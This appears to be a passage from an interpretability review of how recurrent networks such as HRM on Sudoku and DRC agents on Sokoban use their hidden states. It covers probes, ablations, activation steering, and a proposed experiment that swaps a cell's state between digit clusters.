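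A second analysis supports this explanation. It excluded the disturbed cell and grouped the other cells by whether they shared a box, row or column with it. The effects of noise and of removing sparse features were close to chance for all these groups. In Sudoku, the score therefore seems to reflect a cell's effect on itself more than any preference for its box.

The Jacobian gave a different result. In HRM's low-level state, cells in the same column received about 25% of the influence, compared with 7.5% expected by chance. The paper concludes that HRM's sensitivity to constraints is a collective property of the representation. But for small enough random noise, the average squared change in a cell is proportional to the squared size of the corresponding Jacobian block, so the two methods should agree. Their disagreement more likely means the noise was too large for this approximation, or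 the methods measured different outcomes. Repeating the patching with smaller noise would test this.

These experiments show that disturbing a cell's state affects later states. But random noise changes every direction at once, so it cannot show which variable the network uses.

### A Sokoban agent whose plan can be changed

The clearest positive evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent agent called DRC. The agent runs three layers three times before every move and carries its hidden state from one move to the next. This state contains 32 numbers for each square at each layer.

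Researchers trained linear probes on the agent's hidden state. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it would not do so. These probes did far better than similar ones that received only the current board, so the hidden state contained information that a linear probe could not get from the board. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves before acting, the plan that the probes decoded improved over the 15 extra iterations.

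To test whether the agent uses this plan, they built levels with a short and a long route to the goal. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, at every move, and the vector for a suitable direction to the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vectors |
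|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because almost any damage can make an agent fail, but few changes will make it solve the puzzle by a particular worse route. The random vectors were about as long as the trained ones, so the size of the change does not explain the result. Their success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points across only five sets, so some random vectors must have worked quite often. It is also possible that "never" represents a square as blocked, rather than as one the agent's own plan avoids. In either case, later computation uses the direction and changes the route.

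Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plan in individual channels of a similar agent, without using probes. A channel is one of the numbers stored for every square. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which become active on squares where the agent or a box will later move in a certain direction. Erasing the remembered values of these channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

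They also examined the weights that connect one iteration to the next. Some of them copy activity in a path channel to the adjacent square in that channel's direction, which extends the plan by one step. Others carry negative signals back from obstacles and erase the end of a path that leads nowhere. This supports the claim that the network uses this organisation more directly than an ablation can, because it identifies the operation that reads the variable.

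### Why removing a direction from HRM might do nothing

The Sokoban results do not contradict those for HRM, because the experiments used different methods as well as different networks. Bush and colleagues added directions at several squares, repeated the change at every move and predicted a specific outcome, whereas Rodrigues and Kang removed a direction and measured general accuracy. HRM might also rely on a variable in ways that Rodrigues and Kang's test would not detect.

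A network may store the same information redundantly, so removing one copy may not change its output. Suppose it stores a digit twice, as a = 1 and b = 1 for a 7 and as a = −1 and b = −1 for a 4, and later reads a + b. Removing a leaves b, so the sum still has the right sign. Rodrigues and Kang's figures may reflect similar redundancy. When they retrained a violation probe with another random seed, its direction had an average cosine of only 0.71 with the first, an angle of about 45°, so removing one such direction would leave about half the squared length of the other. Training noise could also cause this spread. An analyst could settle the matter by training a new probe after each removal until none beats a constant answer, then comparing the effect of these removals with that of removing the same number of random directions that hold as much variance.

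Later iterations can restore what an ablation removes. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), recurrent maze solvers that received the input at every iteration solved the maze again after researchers erased the whole state at iteration 50. HRM also receives its puzzle repeatedly, and it recovers from most of the damage when z_H is removed early. A fair test must therefore repeat the removal at every update or measure the effect before the next update can repair it. The donor experiment avoids this problem because HRM did not recover when given a plausible state from another puzzle.

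The most active sparse features may be the wrong ones to remove, just as the largest principal axis need not be the most important. Aswal and colleagues found that the effect of a fed-back state was often concentrated in a few directions to which the model's loss was most sensitive. An analyst could rank HRM's features by how sensitive the loss is to them, as Rodrigues and Kang suggest. But a better ranking would not explain why removing mostly inactive features did as much harm as removing the most active ones. The analyst first has to separate the copying error from the effect of the features.

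For HRM, then, the evidence that later computation uses z_H as a whole is good, while the evidence about the violation directions is inconclusive.

### An intervention on clusters

None of these experiments tests clusters directly. Pushing apart cells with different predicted digits improved some puzzle solvers, but it changed many cells at once. Adding noise around an automaton cluster showed that states return to it, but did not test what happens when a state moves to another cluster. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* comes closest to such a test. In its experiment, the choice of starting state determined which of two endpoints HRM approached, but those endpoints belonged to one puzzle and were not clusters shared by many puzzles.

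A better test would be to move the hidden state of one cell in an unfinished Sudoku from one digit cluster to another and measure the effect on the other cells. The output head reads each cell separately, so any change in the other cells must come from later updates that read the altered cell.

Suppose clustering z_H states from one set of puzzles gives one clear group for cells that hold a 4 and another for cells that hold a 7. In a new puzzle, the analyst picks a blank cell whose state falls in the 4 group and replaces that state in one of four ways. Donor states come from the same grid position and outer step in other puzzles, so neither position nor iteration can explain a difference. Let d be the centre of the 7 group minus the centre of the 4 group.

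| New state of the cell | Group it falls in | Prediction if HRM uses the groups |
|---|---|---|
| a donor from the 4 group | 4 | little change in other cells |
| a donor from the 7 group | 7 | 7 becomes less likely in cells that share a row, column or box |
| the cell's own state plus d | 7 | the same fall in 7 |
| a donor from the 7 group minus d | 4 | little change in other cells |

The analyst runs one more outer step and compares how the probability of a 7 changes in the 20 cells that share a unit with the altered cell and in the 60 that do not. If HRM uses the group to represent a 7 in the altered cell, the probability of a 7 should fall mainly in those 20 cells, and the probability of a 4 should rise there if no other 4 rules it out. Adding a random vector of the same length as d shows how much any disturbance of that size changes the probabilities. Because HRM might restore the original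 digit, the analyst also repeats the replacement at every outer step and checks whether the final grid is consistent with the 7.

If all four predictions hold in several separately trained networks, later computation uses the difference between the groups. If the donor from the 7 group works but adding d does not, HRM uses information that the group centres do not capture. If the two 4-group replacements disturb the other cells as much as the 7-group ones do, HRM uses details within the groups, and the clusters are only the analyst's summary. If nothing changes even under repeated replacement, HRM does not use the digit of that cell at that stage, even if the states separate clearly by digit.
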